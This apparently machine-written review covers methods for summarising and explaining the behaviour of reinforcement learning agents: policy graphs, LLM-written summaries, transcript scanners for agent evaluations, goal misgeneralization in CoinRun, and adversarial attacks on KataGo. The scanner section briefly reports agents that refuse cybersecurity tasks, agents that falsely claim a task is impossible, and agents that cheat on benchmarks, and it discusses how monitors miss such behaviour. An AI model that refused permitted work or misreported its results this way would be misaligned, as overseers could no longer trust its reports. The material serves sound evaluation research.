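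Predictions of the agent's actions several steps ahead were reliable when the factory had no random events, but with random events they became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went. Topin and Veloso had assumed that the next group of states depends only on the current group, which is often false when a group contains different states.

### Eight squares in three groups

In an invented example of what can go wrong, a robot patrols a grid of two rows and four columns. The top row has squares 1 to 4 from left to right, and the bottom row has squares 5 to 8. The robot always goes clockwise, moving right along the top row, down from 4 to 8, left along the bottom row, and up from 5 to 1. Someone groups the squares by column into a left end, a middle and a right end, and calculates the arrows from many laps.

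| Current group | Next: left end | Next: middle | Next: right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end (1, 5) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Middle (2, 3, 6, 7) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Right end (4, 8) | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Every number in the table is correct, but the middle group combines squares where the robot acts differently. The robot always goes right on squares 2 and 3 and left on squares 6 and 7, but in the graph it seems to pick a direction at random. Zahavy and colleagues warn that if a cluster contains states in which the agent does different things, the agent will appear to choose between them by chance.

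The graph also contains a path that the robot never takes, from the left end into the middle and back to the left end. According to the arrows, a robot that has just entered the middle from the left is as likely to turn back as to cross, but the real robot always crosses. Its direction depends on where it came from, and the grouped states don't include that information.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) describes the same problem in an example with five states. When two of them are merged, the result of an action in the merged state depends on the previous action. Any single probability for the merged state must therefore be an average that depends on how much weight each original state gets. In a policy graph, the weights come from how often the agent visited each state during recording. If someone recorded the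 robot only on the top row, the arrow from the middle to the left end would disappear, even though the policy would be the same.

Grouping by action first, as Topin and Veloso do, would fix both errors. The groups would be "right" (1, 2, 3), "down" (4), "left" (6, 7, 8) and "up" (5), and the graph would show them in the correct order. The timing would still be wrong. The robot always takes three steps to the right, but in the graph it has a two-thirds chance of staying in the "right" group on each step, so only 15% of passes through the group would last exactly three steps.

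Zahavy and colleagues had a similar problem with an agent that walked through a maze to a ball and back. The two routes overlapped, so grouping states by location mixed the outward trip with the return. The groups made sense only after they placed the return trip on a separate part of the map, using the fact that the agent had already reached the ball.

A program can also look for groups that make the agent's next group easy to predict. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) grouped 5,000 steps from a simulated running robot. They tried every number of groups from 2 to 20 and chose 10, which left the least uncertainty about the next group, measured as average entropy. In the patrol example, this uncertainty is 1.25 bits when the squares are grouped by column and 0.69 bits when they are grouped by action, so the measure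 favors the better graph. It can't be the only criterion, because putting all eight squares in one group would make the next group perfectly predictable and the graph useless.

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter requirement that, for each action, all states in a group have nearly the same Q-value under the best policy. This would keep the two rows in separate groups as long as going the wrong way reduces the robot's reward enough.

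### CAPS: groups with labels in plain language

Topin and Veloso's nodes have identifiers such as "b16", which mean nothing to most people. McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, wanted graphs that people without technical knowledge could read. Their program records fewer than 500 steps and groups them with a decision tree, using the agent's action and the value of the state as well as the state itself. Cutting the tree at a greater depth gives more and smaller groups. The program chooses the depth that minimizes

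ζ + H + α|C|,

where ζ is the error in the values that the graph predicts, H is the average entropy of the actions within a group, |C| is the number of groups, and α sets the penalty for a large graph. The middle group of the patrol example would have an entropy of 1 bit, since the robot goes left half the time and right half the time. The program would avoid this merge unless the penalty for extra groups was high enough to outweigh it.

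The program labels each group with short descriptions that the user writes in advance, such as "moving left slowly" or "at the bottom". It includes a description if it is true of more than a certain share of the group's states. It joins two descriptions with "and" if they tend to be true together, and with "or" otherwise. An older method by Hayes and Shah accepted only descriptions that were true of every state, and often produced no label.

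Under the looser rule, a label may be false for some of the states it covers. It can also contain almost no information. One label for an agent that balances a pole on a cart includes the words "cart is either moving left or right". *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a method that keeps only the most common combinations of descriptions in each group and reports what those combinations have in common. The text is cleaner because the method ignores unusual states. Some of the methods that Saulières reviews avoid inaccurate labels by grouping states only if exactly the same descriptions are true of them. The label then fits every state in the group, but the agent may still act differently in those states.

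### Reading a graph of Mountain Car

McCalmon and colleagues used Mountain Car to test their graphs on people. In this game, a car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on the right, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. In the graph, the agent mixes all three actions near the bottom, then usually stops accelerating once the car is high on the left slope and lets gravity carry it across. McCalmon and colleagues attribute the mixture at the bottom to a partly random policy. It could also come from merging states in which the agent follows different consistent rules, and the graph alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

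The study had 163 participants, according to the fuller account in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023). Each participant saw one of three pictures of the car, and all but a control group also saw one kind of graph. They picked the node that matched the picture, learned the correct answer, and predicted the car's next action.

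| What people saw | Participants | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso's graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues' graph | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS graph | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The abstract of the 2022 paper reports a larger gap, 80% against 10%, but only for the 20 people in each group who took the longest. The 70% and 16% in the table cover all participants. The advantage over both other graphs was statistically significant.

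The comparison mainly tests labels, because the other two kinds of graph had no text. Only one of the 39 people with Topin and Veloso's graph found the right node, which is unsurprising because the nodes had only identifiers. Testing whether CAPS also forms better groups would have required similar labels on all three kinds of graph. In a separate test without people, the CAPS graphs predicted the agents' actions about as well as the others or better in every environment except one simple grid world.

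The task also involved looking up an answer more than generalizing. Someone who found the right node could read the likely action from its arrows, and 32 of the 36 people who found it in the CAPS graph then chose correctly. Looking up the answer is still useful, since only one of the 33 people without a graph predicted the action correctly, while random guessing among the three actions would be right a third of the time. Most people probably assumed that the car would accelerate towards the goal. Labeled graphs can therefore correct a strong wrong expectation, at least for three pictures from one game.

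Liu and colleagues later added the expected number of steps to the goal and the probability of failure to each node, and let students ask what would happen if the agent acted differently. For Mountain Car, 21 of 44 students (48%) felt more confident afterwards that they understood the agent, and eight felt less confident. The abstract gives the share who became more confident as at least 68.2%, which doesn't match the paper's table. The study had no comparison group, so it's unclear how much the questions contributed. The failure probability is also an average over the states in the node. If the agent is safe in nine states and certain to fail in the tenth, the node will show a 10% risk, and a viewer can't tell that all of it comes from one recognizable situation.

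### Graphs for teams of agents

Making a separate graph for each member of a team also hides how the members' actions fit together. Suppose two robots can each fight a fire or rescue a victim. In 40% of missions, robot 1 fights the fire and robot 2 rescues the victim. In 30% they do the reverse, and in the other 30% they both fight the fire. Each robot therefore fights the fire in most missions. Someone comparing the two graphs may conclude that the victim will usually be left behind, although one robot attempts a rescue in 70% of missions.

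In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng summarize the whole team's behavior with a Hasse diagram, which shows a partial order. Each node shows a task and the robots that completed it. An arrow from one task to another means the first came before the second. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown or doesn't matter. The program goes through each robot's sequence of tasks in one mission, adds the nodes and arrows, and then deletes arrows that repeat what a longer path already shows. Boggess and colleagues proved that no path in the diagram contradicts the order in which any robot did its tasks, and that each robot's full sequence appears in it.

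For a rescue mission with nine robots and seven tasks, the diagram had eight nodes and about eight arrows. Separate policy graphs for the nine robots had 534 nodes and 525 arrows in total. This comparison overstates the difference in size, because each diagram covers one mission and the policy graphs cover 100. All 100 missions in this setting produced different diagrams, so a summary that showed three of them would leave out the other 97.

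The user study had 20 participants, each of whom used both kinds of summary. They answered questions such as which robots were most likely to do a task and whether one task always had to come before another. The researchers converted each Hasse diagram into a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of rules about the order. Participants saw these instead of the diagrams, for the three most frequent plans, along with each plan's probability. They answered 4.25 of six questions correctly on average with these summaries and 3.1 with the separate policy graphs (p ≤ 0.01). Part of the improvement may come from using tables and written rules instead of flowcharts.

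Of seven qualities that participants rated, including understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness, only completeness was significantly higher with the new summaries (p ≤ 0.04). Seven tests would have roughly a 30% chance of producing at least one result below 0.05 even if the summaries were equally good. Participants knew how many questions they had answered correctly before they gave their ratings, so the similar ratings weren't simply due to people not knowing they had done better. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have found the flowchart layout of the policy graphs more familiar.

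In a second study, 21 people received written answers to specific questions, such as when certain robots would do a task. The new answers listed both the conditions that had to be met and those that might need to be met. People made more correct predictions with these than with the older kind of answer, and this time all seven ratings also improved.

### Turning a graph back into examples

The main advantage of a graph over a set of clips is that it covers all the recorded states and shows how often the agent moves between them. For example, a graph of Sequeira and Gervasio's cautious Frogger agent could include an arrow from "on the road" to "out of moves" with its probability. But the graph can only be as complete as the recording. An event that happens once in 1,000 steps on average has a 61% chance of not appearing in a 500-step recording. The graph will also have no node for any situation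 the agent never met.

The graph can also be wrong about some of the states inside a group. Suppose a group contains 100 states of a car on a street, and the car keeps going in 98 of them and brakes for a child in the other two. A graph that labels the group "keep going" matches the car's behavior in 98% of the states, but a viewer won't learn that the car brakes for children. Researchers usually measure a policy graph's accuracy by the share of actions it predicts correctly, which gives these two states the same weight as any others.

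Showing examples from each group lets viewers check what the group contains. Zahavy and colleagues represented each group by the average of its screens, which can produce a picture of something that never happened. In the patrol example, the average position in the middle group is halfway between the two rows, where the robot never goes. A real state close to the center of the group is a better choice, but one example is not always enough. A single clip that starts on square 2 would suggest that the robot always moves right when it is in the middle of the grid.

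A better rule is to show one clip for each common action in a group and state how often the agent takes that action. Each clip should begin before the agent enters the group and end after it leaves. Two clips, one of the robot going from square 1 to square 4 and one of it going from square 8 to square 5, would correct both errors in the three-group graph, because viewers would see that the robot always crosses and that its direction depends on the row.

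But the number of clips grows quickly. A graph with 20 groups and two common actions in each would need 40 clips, compared with five in a typical HIGHLIGHTS summary. Huang and colleagues kept the number down by clustering only the critical states, but this gives up complete coverage, which is the reason for making a graph. A developer could instead show the whole graph and choose clips only for the groups in which the agent's actions vary most, since the labels and arrows are least informative there.

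## SySLLM: written summaries of many episodes compared with clips

Viewers of clips and graphs have to work out the agent's strategy themselves. A language model can do this for them by reading a record of many episodes and describing the patterns it finds. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with SySLLM, a program that produces a page of text instead of a video.

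### From episodes to a page of text

SySLLM makes a summary in four steps:

1. Run the agent for a number of episodes and use fixed rules to turn each observation and action into words. For example, the record might state that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left, and that it moves forward.
2. Give this record to a language model, along with a description of the task and instructions to look for recurring behavior.
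3. If the record is too long for the model to read at once, divide it into parts, have the model summarize each part, and then have it summarize the summaries.
4. Have the model write several candidate summaries and keep one.

To choose a candidate, the program uses a second model that turns each text Tᵢ into a list of numbers φ(Tᵢ), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It calculates the average of the K candidates,

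c = (1/K) Σᵢ φ(Tᵢ),

and ranks them by their distance from it, ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖. It keeps the one in the middle of the ranking, such as the fifth closest of ten. Admoni and colleagues found that candidates near the average made more general statements, while those further away had more detail about particular situations. The rule is a compromise between the two. It makes an eccentric summary less likely, but it never compares a candidate with the agent's behavior. If eight of the ten candidates contain the same false claim, the chosen one probably will too.

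The main tests used Unlock, a small grid world in which an agent has 70 steps to pick up a key and open a door. One agent saw a wide area in front of it and succeeded in 93% of episodes. A short-sighted agent saw only a three-by-three area and succeeded in 77%. A third agent acted at random and essentially never succeeded. The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, read 50 episodes from each agent.

### The model generalizes instead of the viewer

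Readers of a SySLLM summary see the language model's conclusions but not the behavior behind them. The model can draw on far more behavior than anyone would watch, which helps it identify habits spread over many unremarkable steps. For example, its summary of the short-sighted agent describes a habit that a HIGHLIGHTS summary could easily miss: the agent follows the wall on the right, moving forward until something is in the way and then turning.

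The model can find only patterns that the captions preserve. If an agent turns in response to a wall's color but the captions omit color, the model has to attribute the turns to something else or describe them as random.

The 2025 version of the paper by Admoni and colleagues includes the full summary of the agent with the wide view, which contains several mistakes. The summary refers to 70 episodes, although the researchers recorded 50. The wrong number may come from the 70-step limit. The summary also concludes that the agent has a "limited perception range" and might do better with a wider view. The prompt included an instruction to work out the agent's field of vision, which may have led the model to report a limitation. The summary of the short-sighted agent contains nearly the same claim, so it can't help a reader tell the two agents apart, even though their fields of vision are the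 main difference between them.

The summary also omits the agent's failures, even though the prompt gave success rates as an example of what to include. It reports success in 15 to 25 steps and no evidence that the agent ever got stuck. But an agent that fails 7% of the time should fail in three or four of 50 episodes, and the chance of no failures is under 3%. A newer language model would probably count the episodes correctly, but a prompt that emphasizes recurring behavior would still favor the 93% of episodes that succeed over the 7% that fail. Summarizing in stages can make the problem worse, because a disaster in one part of a long record reaches the final summary only if the model mentions it in the summary of that part and again when it combines the summaries.

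### What the experts could check

To test the summaries, Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning to write their own. Each expert watched a video of about 120 seconds per agent and followed nearly the same instructions as the model. The researchers then split the summaries into claims and compared the experts' claims with the model's, giving one point for a match and half for a partial match.

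Recall measures the share of the experts' content that also appeared in the model's summary. It averaged 0.840 over eight agents. Precision measures the share of the model's claims that the experts supported, including claims they had not made themselves but accepted when they saw them. It averaged 0.839. Admoni and colleagues describe this as minimal hallucination, which is generous, because the model lost about a sixth of the possible points for precision.

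Every expert rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles." The agent receives its view of the grid automatically at every step and has no separate action for checking, so it is hard to imagine what checking would look like. The model may have produced this claim because walls appeared repeatedly in the captions.

The experts were a limited standard of comparison because they had watched only two minutes of behavior. They could not confirm that a habit held across 50 episodes or rule out a failure in three of them. They might have rejected a real pattern in the summary because the video didn't show it, or accepted a plausible claim that they would never have made on their own. The scores therefore measure how well the text agrees with people's impressions of a short video rather than how well it describes the policy.

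The experts did not always agree with each other. For the agent with the wide view, recall was 0.50 against one expert's summary and 0.92 against another's. The paper reports that experts gave identical scores 70% of the time and that agreement was 0.72 after correcting for chance. These figures can't both be right if they measure the same thing, because correcting for chance can't increase agreement.

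### People preferred the text but did not recognize agents better

The user study's 192 participants first watched a two-minute video of an agent. They then saw a written summary of the agent and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video, which shows varied high-stakes moments. Some participants saw the written summary first, and others saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video first. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video was a reasonable baseline, with 20 highlights chosen from 300 episodes.

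People rated the written summaries higher than the clips on all eight qualities in the questionnaire, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% preferred them overall. They then tried to recognize each of the three agents from short videos, with one group using only the written summaries and the other only the clips. Both groups did better than guessing, but they did not differ significantly for any agent. Which group did better varied by agent, and the study could have missed a moderate advantage for either kind of summary.

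For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate (p = 0.39).

A preference for text is weak evidence of understanding. Participants judged whether the summary "seemed complete," and a fluent text can seem complete even if it omits every failure. The study design probably also favored the text, because participants had just watched the agent for two minutes and another video offered them more of the same.

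One participant, who had noticed the agent turning unexpectedly, commented that they liked that the text explained why. But the language model had only a record of what the agent saw, what it did and how much reward it received, so any reason it gave was a guess. A wrong reason might have satisfied the participant just as well. To test this, researchers could add a false but plausible pattern to some of the summaries and see whether readers' ratings or confidence fell.

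Admoni (2026) warns in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that fluent explanations can create a false sense of understanding. The more abstract and fluent they become, the harder it is to check whether they match the agent's behavior. The recognition task is therefore better evidence than people's preferences, though preferences still matter because a summary is useless if nobody wants to read it. The task doesn't show that text is better or worse than clips.

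### Testing an explanation by following it

A more direct test is to turn a written explanation into rules and check whether they reproduce the agent's behavior. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* does this with template-based text, such as a statement that the agent tilts an antenna upwards when interference is below medium and the signal is weak. The program checks how many recorded states match no rule, how often the rules choose the agent's action, and whether the same condition appears under different actions. It can also use the rules to perform the task and measure the resulting reward.

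These measures can rank descriptions differently. In a simulated phone network, one set of rules matched 80% of the agent's actions and earned a reward of 10.10, while another matched only 70% but earned 10.88. The agent itself earned 11.08. A description can therefore get many actions wrong and still capture those that matter for the reward, or get most actions right and miss some that matter.

The tests also show that leaving out rare states can make the explanations better at predicting the agent's actions. When the program wrote its explanations from every recorded state, the resulting rules matched 63.1% of the actions, compared with 67.4% when it used only the most common combinations, which made up about 70% of each group. A description includes only what a group's states have in common, so one odd state can remove a useful condition from it. The paper treats such states as probable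 outliers. Leaving them out is reasonable for predicting ordinary actions, but it would also drop the two states in which the car from the previous section brakes for a child.

The researchers used templates because the three language models they tried lost some information and made mistakes in presenting the data. SySLLM's freer text is harder to turn into rules, but many of its claims are still testable. A program could count how often the short-sighted agent turns right at a wall, but someone would have to define "checks for walls" before a program could count that.

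### Runs that nobody has time to read

Agents built on language models already produce text, so they don't need captions, but the text is long. A transcript records the agent's instructions, messages and use of tools. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the institute's tests produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. People therefore rely on other language models to pick out the parts to read, and these models act as a selection rule.

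One approach is to define a behavior and search for it. Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, can summarize, search and group transcripts. Users can also turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed rubric, which a language model applies to every run. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool from the AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, runs similar searches called scanners. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, used Inspect Scout to find runs in which agents refused to do cybersecurity tasks. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed clear refusals that were worded differently, so they had a language model sort each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

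This scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 labeled samples for detecting whether a refusal had occurred. (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.) But a scanner can score this well and still miss behavior that its designers didn't think to include in their definition of a refusal. While checking the results, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up and claimed that the task was impossible, and they had to add this behavior to the definition.

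*Hodoscope (2026)* describes a tool that doesn't need a definition of what to look for. It splits each run into individual actions, has a language model describe each one without task details, and maps similar descriptions close together. It then compares groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same test, and directs the reviewer to actions that are unusually common in one group. In three tests, reviewers reached a confirmed problem within the first four actions, with 6 to 23 times less effort than sampling actions evenly. Like a contrastive summary of two agents, this approach won't highlight a fault that is equally common in every group.

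Another approach is to label an entire run so that a reviewer can see its overall shape. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) did this for an agent that spent about 13 million tokens, or pieces of text, on a machine-learning research project. The agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and delegated much of the work to 79 helper agents. The same model then read each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times and gave it one label, such as "debugging" or "writing up." A timeline shows the labels next to recorded events, such as messages from the human operator, and reviewers can trace each label back to the original text.

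Only two of the 580 outputs received the label "hypothesising," compared with 56 for "reflecting." The agent may have done very little to develop new ideas, but each output could have only one main label, so a hypothesis that appeared during debugging would not show up. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behavior was absent. The labels for helper agents describe what the main agent asked them to do, which may not be what they did.

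### How much do the scanners miss?

Researchers usually check the passages that a scanner flags, since these are easy to find. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025)* reports that on three benchmarks, human reviewers agreed with 87% of Docent's 49 flags, all of its 31 and 94% of its 36. These figures are encouraging, but they measure only precision. If 100 runs contain cheating and a scanner flags ten of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% even though it missed 90. The paper did not measure misses because they are much harder to find in long transcripts.

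Agreement between repeated readings can't reveal misses either, because a model that overlooks the same thing every time will also produce consistent readings. In the 13-million-token run, 82% of the outputs received the same research label in all five readings. The same model also did the research and labeled it, which calls for further caution because Dubois and colleagues note that language models sometimes favor their own outputs when grading.

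*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners with human judgments on four kinds of flaws in tests of AI agents, such as broken tools and answers that the agent could find without doing the task. The scanners found real flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people would be unlikely to find by reading random transcripts. But they missed others, and their performance varied widely between benchmarks, kinds of flaws and scanner models. The comparison could also underestimate how many flaws the scanners missed, because the human reviewers could see the scanners' results while judging the final test transcripts, which may have made them more likely to overlook the same flaws.

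Misses determine how much a clean result is worth. If a share p of transcripts contain a flaw and the scanner detects each one with probability s, the chance that it flags nothing in n transcripts is

(1 − ps)ⁿ.

Mohl and colleagues assumed that a scanner would catch half of the flaws and calculated that about 120 clean transcripts would be enough to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more. If 5% of transcripts were flawed, such a scanner would have just under a 5% chance of finding no flaws in 120 transcripts. If the scanner caught only one flaw in ten, that chance would be 55%, so a clean report would be little evidence that the rate was below 5%.

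To estimate s, Dubois and colleagues recommend that people also read a sample of the transcripts that the scanner did not flag, ideally without knowing which ones it flagged. If the behavior is rare, a random sample may contain no examples of it, so they suggest first using a broader scanner and then having people label what it finds. For example, if the target is cheating by searching for answers, the broader scanner could flag all internet use. This gives reviewers more cases to examine, but it can't reveal cases that both scanners miss.

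### Linking each sentence to clips

A written summary can state how often something happened and describe habits that unfold too slowly to show in a short clip. But the model may invent patterns or omit rare events, and readers can't detect either error from a well-written summary alone.

Admoni and colleagues suggest showing clips from the agent's record next to each pattern the model describes. Transcript tools already do something similar. Dubois and colleagues recommend making scanners cite the relevant passage, because scanners sometimes report content that clearly isn't there, and a citation makes this easy to catch. Requiring clips would probably rule out the claim about checking for walls too, since someone would have to find a clip of the agent doing it.

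Supporting clips are not enough for a general claim, however. Suppose a summary states that an agent always turns right at walls, but the agent turned right only 310 of the 400 times it reached one and turned left the other 90. A program could easily find three clips that support the claim, and they would make a false sentence more convincing. The program should instead find every situation to which the sentence applies, report that it was true in 310 of 400, and show a few random clips of right turns and of left turns. The reader could then correct "always" to "usually" and perhaps notice what the 90 exceptions have in common.

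Links also can't help with events that the text never mentions, because there is no sentence to attach them to. To find these events, the program needs a search that doesn't depend on what the language model wrote. In Unlock, the summary could come with a list of every episode that reached 70 steps without opening the door. For the agent with the wide view, that list would probably have contained three or four episodes, and a reader could have watched them all in a few minutes.

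## Agents that look right in every clip and fail elsewhere

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent's only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, and it learned to finish the levels reliably. Anyone who watched clips of it playing these levels would probably conclude that it was trying to reach the coin.

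The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end of the level, as competently as before. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The training clips fit "seek the coin" and "go right" equally well, so no selection of them could have shown viewers which goal the agent had learned.

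A third goal, reaching the wall, also fits the training clips. To test it, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached this wall 114 times and each time went straight through and kept moving right.

| Possible goal | Coin at the far right | Coin somewhere else | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs to the right end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
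| Reach the wall | Runs to the right end | Runs to the right end | Stops at the wall or returns to it |
| Go right | Runs to the right end | Runs to the right end | Keeps going |
| What the agent did | Ran to the right end | Generally ran to the right end | Kept going all 114 times |

### Why moving the coin isn't always enough

After the move, many clips would still show the agent getting the coin, because the coin is often on its route. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small lead may come entirely from having learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. About 7% of the time, five random clips of this agent would all show it getting the coin. More often, it would get the coin in some clips and miss it in others, and a viewer could easily conclude that it was trying to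 get the coin but wasn't very good at it. The most useful clip shows the agent running past a coin within easy reach.

More varied training levels reduce the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. But viewers see far fewer levels than the agent does. If 2% of levels have a moved coin, five random clips will show none of those levels about 90% of the time. Clips of an agent that learned to seek the coin would then look much the same as clips of one that learned to go right.

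Choosing clips by the agent's own estimates might not help either. The CoinRun agent had a critic, a network that guides the policy's training by estimating how much reward will follow from each state. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. In their example with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall but the agent ran on past it, so the critic and the policy had learned different wrong goals.

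Choosing situations by estimates like these gives poor evidence of an agent's goals. A summary of the states the critic rated highest would show the agent reaching the wall, although its policy was just to move right. The moment when the agent passes a coin would probably not stand out, because the critic's estimate hardly depends on the coin.

Sometimes the training doesn't settle what the correct behavior would be. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line was in the way. A viewer of the training clips would have no basis for predicting this, because the target in them was always both yellow and a diagonal line.

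### Go programs that lose to bad players

The researchers changed the game in CoinRun, but KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, has a weakness that can be exploited without changing the rules. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it. This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, even though human amateurs can beat it.

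Its main trick is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts can learn the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Strong players rarely produce such positions, so a viewer could watch many ordinary games, including the most exciting moments of each, and see only excellent play.

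In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. They trained the program on hand-made examples of the trap, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and replaced its type of neural network. Some of these defenses stopped the known attacks, but none withstood attackers trained to beat the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. Genuine clips of a repaired program escaping the original trap would therefore still give the false impression that the weakness was gone.

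KataGo still plays to win but misjudges the position, while the CoinRun agent handles the level well but heads for the wrong place. Both failures occur in states that ordinary play doesn't reach, so choosing better clips of ordinary play won't reveal them.

### What connects shown states to unshown ones

Suppose a toy world has 20 states and four possible actions, and a summary shows the agent's action in five of them. The number of policies that match all five examples is

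4¹⁵ = 1,073,741,824.

Exactly a quarter of these policies take each action in any state the summary leaves out. So if every policy is equally plausible at the start, the viewer learns nothing from the examples about the other 15 states. Showing ten states instead of five leaves about a million policies, still evenly divided in every unshown state. People can learn about unshown states from examples only because they also assume some connection between states.

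One such assumption is that the agent competently pursues a goal. With it, a viewer could predict a robot's route from the trade-offs it made between mud and extra steps. But this works only if the examples rule out the other plausible goals. Langosco and colleagues compare their result to a distinction that Amin and Singh made in inverse reinforcement learning. Reward functions that differ only in scale lead to the same behavior, so someone who only wants to predict actions doesn't need to tell them apart. Other reward functions agree in every situation observed so far but call for different actions elsewhere, such as rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the right-hand end. Telling these apart requires examples from a new situation.

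Another possible assumption is smoothness, which means that the agent acts similarly in similar states. If a car's steering angle can change by at most L degrees for each meter that it moves sideways, then

|π(s) − π(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′),

where π gives the angle and d is the sideways distance between two otherwise identical states. If L is 5 and the car steers 2 degrees to the right in one state, then one meter over it must steer somewhere between 3 degrees left and 7 degrees right. This is a real constraint, but someone has to establish L, and neural networks can change their output abruptly.

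A viewer and an agent may also differ in which states they treat as similar. To a person, moving the coin changes the whole task, but the CoinRun agent behaved as if almost nothing had changed. A viewer who expected it to turn back for the coin would be wrong because its policy was smooth and kept producing similar actions after the coin moved.

Knowing what kind of rule an agent follows helps most in predicting its behavior outside the clips. Suppose an automatic brake is known to operate whenever the gap ahead is below some fixed distance. If a summary shows it braking at 20 meters but not at 30, only its behavior at gaps between 20 and 30 meters remains uncertain. A neural network isn't guaranteed to follow such a rule, and might brake at 20 meters for cars but not for bicycles.

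### Four errors that need different remedies

A viewer's wrong prediction can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Cause of the error | Example | What more random clips would do | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never visited the state during recording | A coin in the middle of the level | Nothing, if the levels stay the same | Changing the level or the starting point |
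| The state is rare, and the sample missed it | A fault that occurs once in 1,000 episodes | Help, but only in very large numbers | Having a program search the recordings |
| The agent's own scores marked the state as unimportant | An agent that hasn't learned to fear ghosts | Help, if the fault is common | Scores from people or from other agents |
| The viewer generalized wrongly from genuine clips | Assuming that a car always merges ahead | Help, if they include the other behavior | Testing the viewer's predictions |

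These causes can combine. A person who watches the CoinRun agent in training never sees the coin moved, and also guesses, reasonably but wrongly, that the agent has learned to go to the coin. Even a viewer who knows which situations are missing may not act on that knowledge. In Huang and colleagues' study, missing critical states did not significantly lower participants' trust in a Pong policy.

### How much fifty clean episodes can prove

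Random clips have one major advantage over selected ones, which is that they support a calculation. Suppose someone watches n episodes drawn at random and sees no failures. If the agent fails in a share p of all episodes, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 50 episodes, the limit is 5.8%. An agent that fails once in every 20 episodes could easily have produced this clean record.

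| Random episodes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1 of 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The first row covers the typical length of a summary. Five episodes without a failure can't rule out even an agent that fails in four out of ten. The last column matters for agents that will run many times. Someone who watches 50 episodes will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 1,000, but an agent that completes 10,000 episodes a day will fail that way about ten times a day.

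The calculation assumes that the viewer recognizes a failure and that future episodes are like the recorded ones. The CoinRun agent could complete 3,000 training levels without showing that it had the wrong goal, and the 0.1% limit would then hold only for levels with the coin on the right. KataGo's opponent decides which positions come up, so a failure rate from ordinary games doesn't predict how often KataGo would lose to someone who knows the trick.

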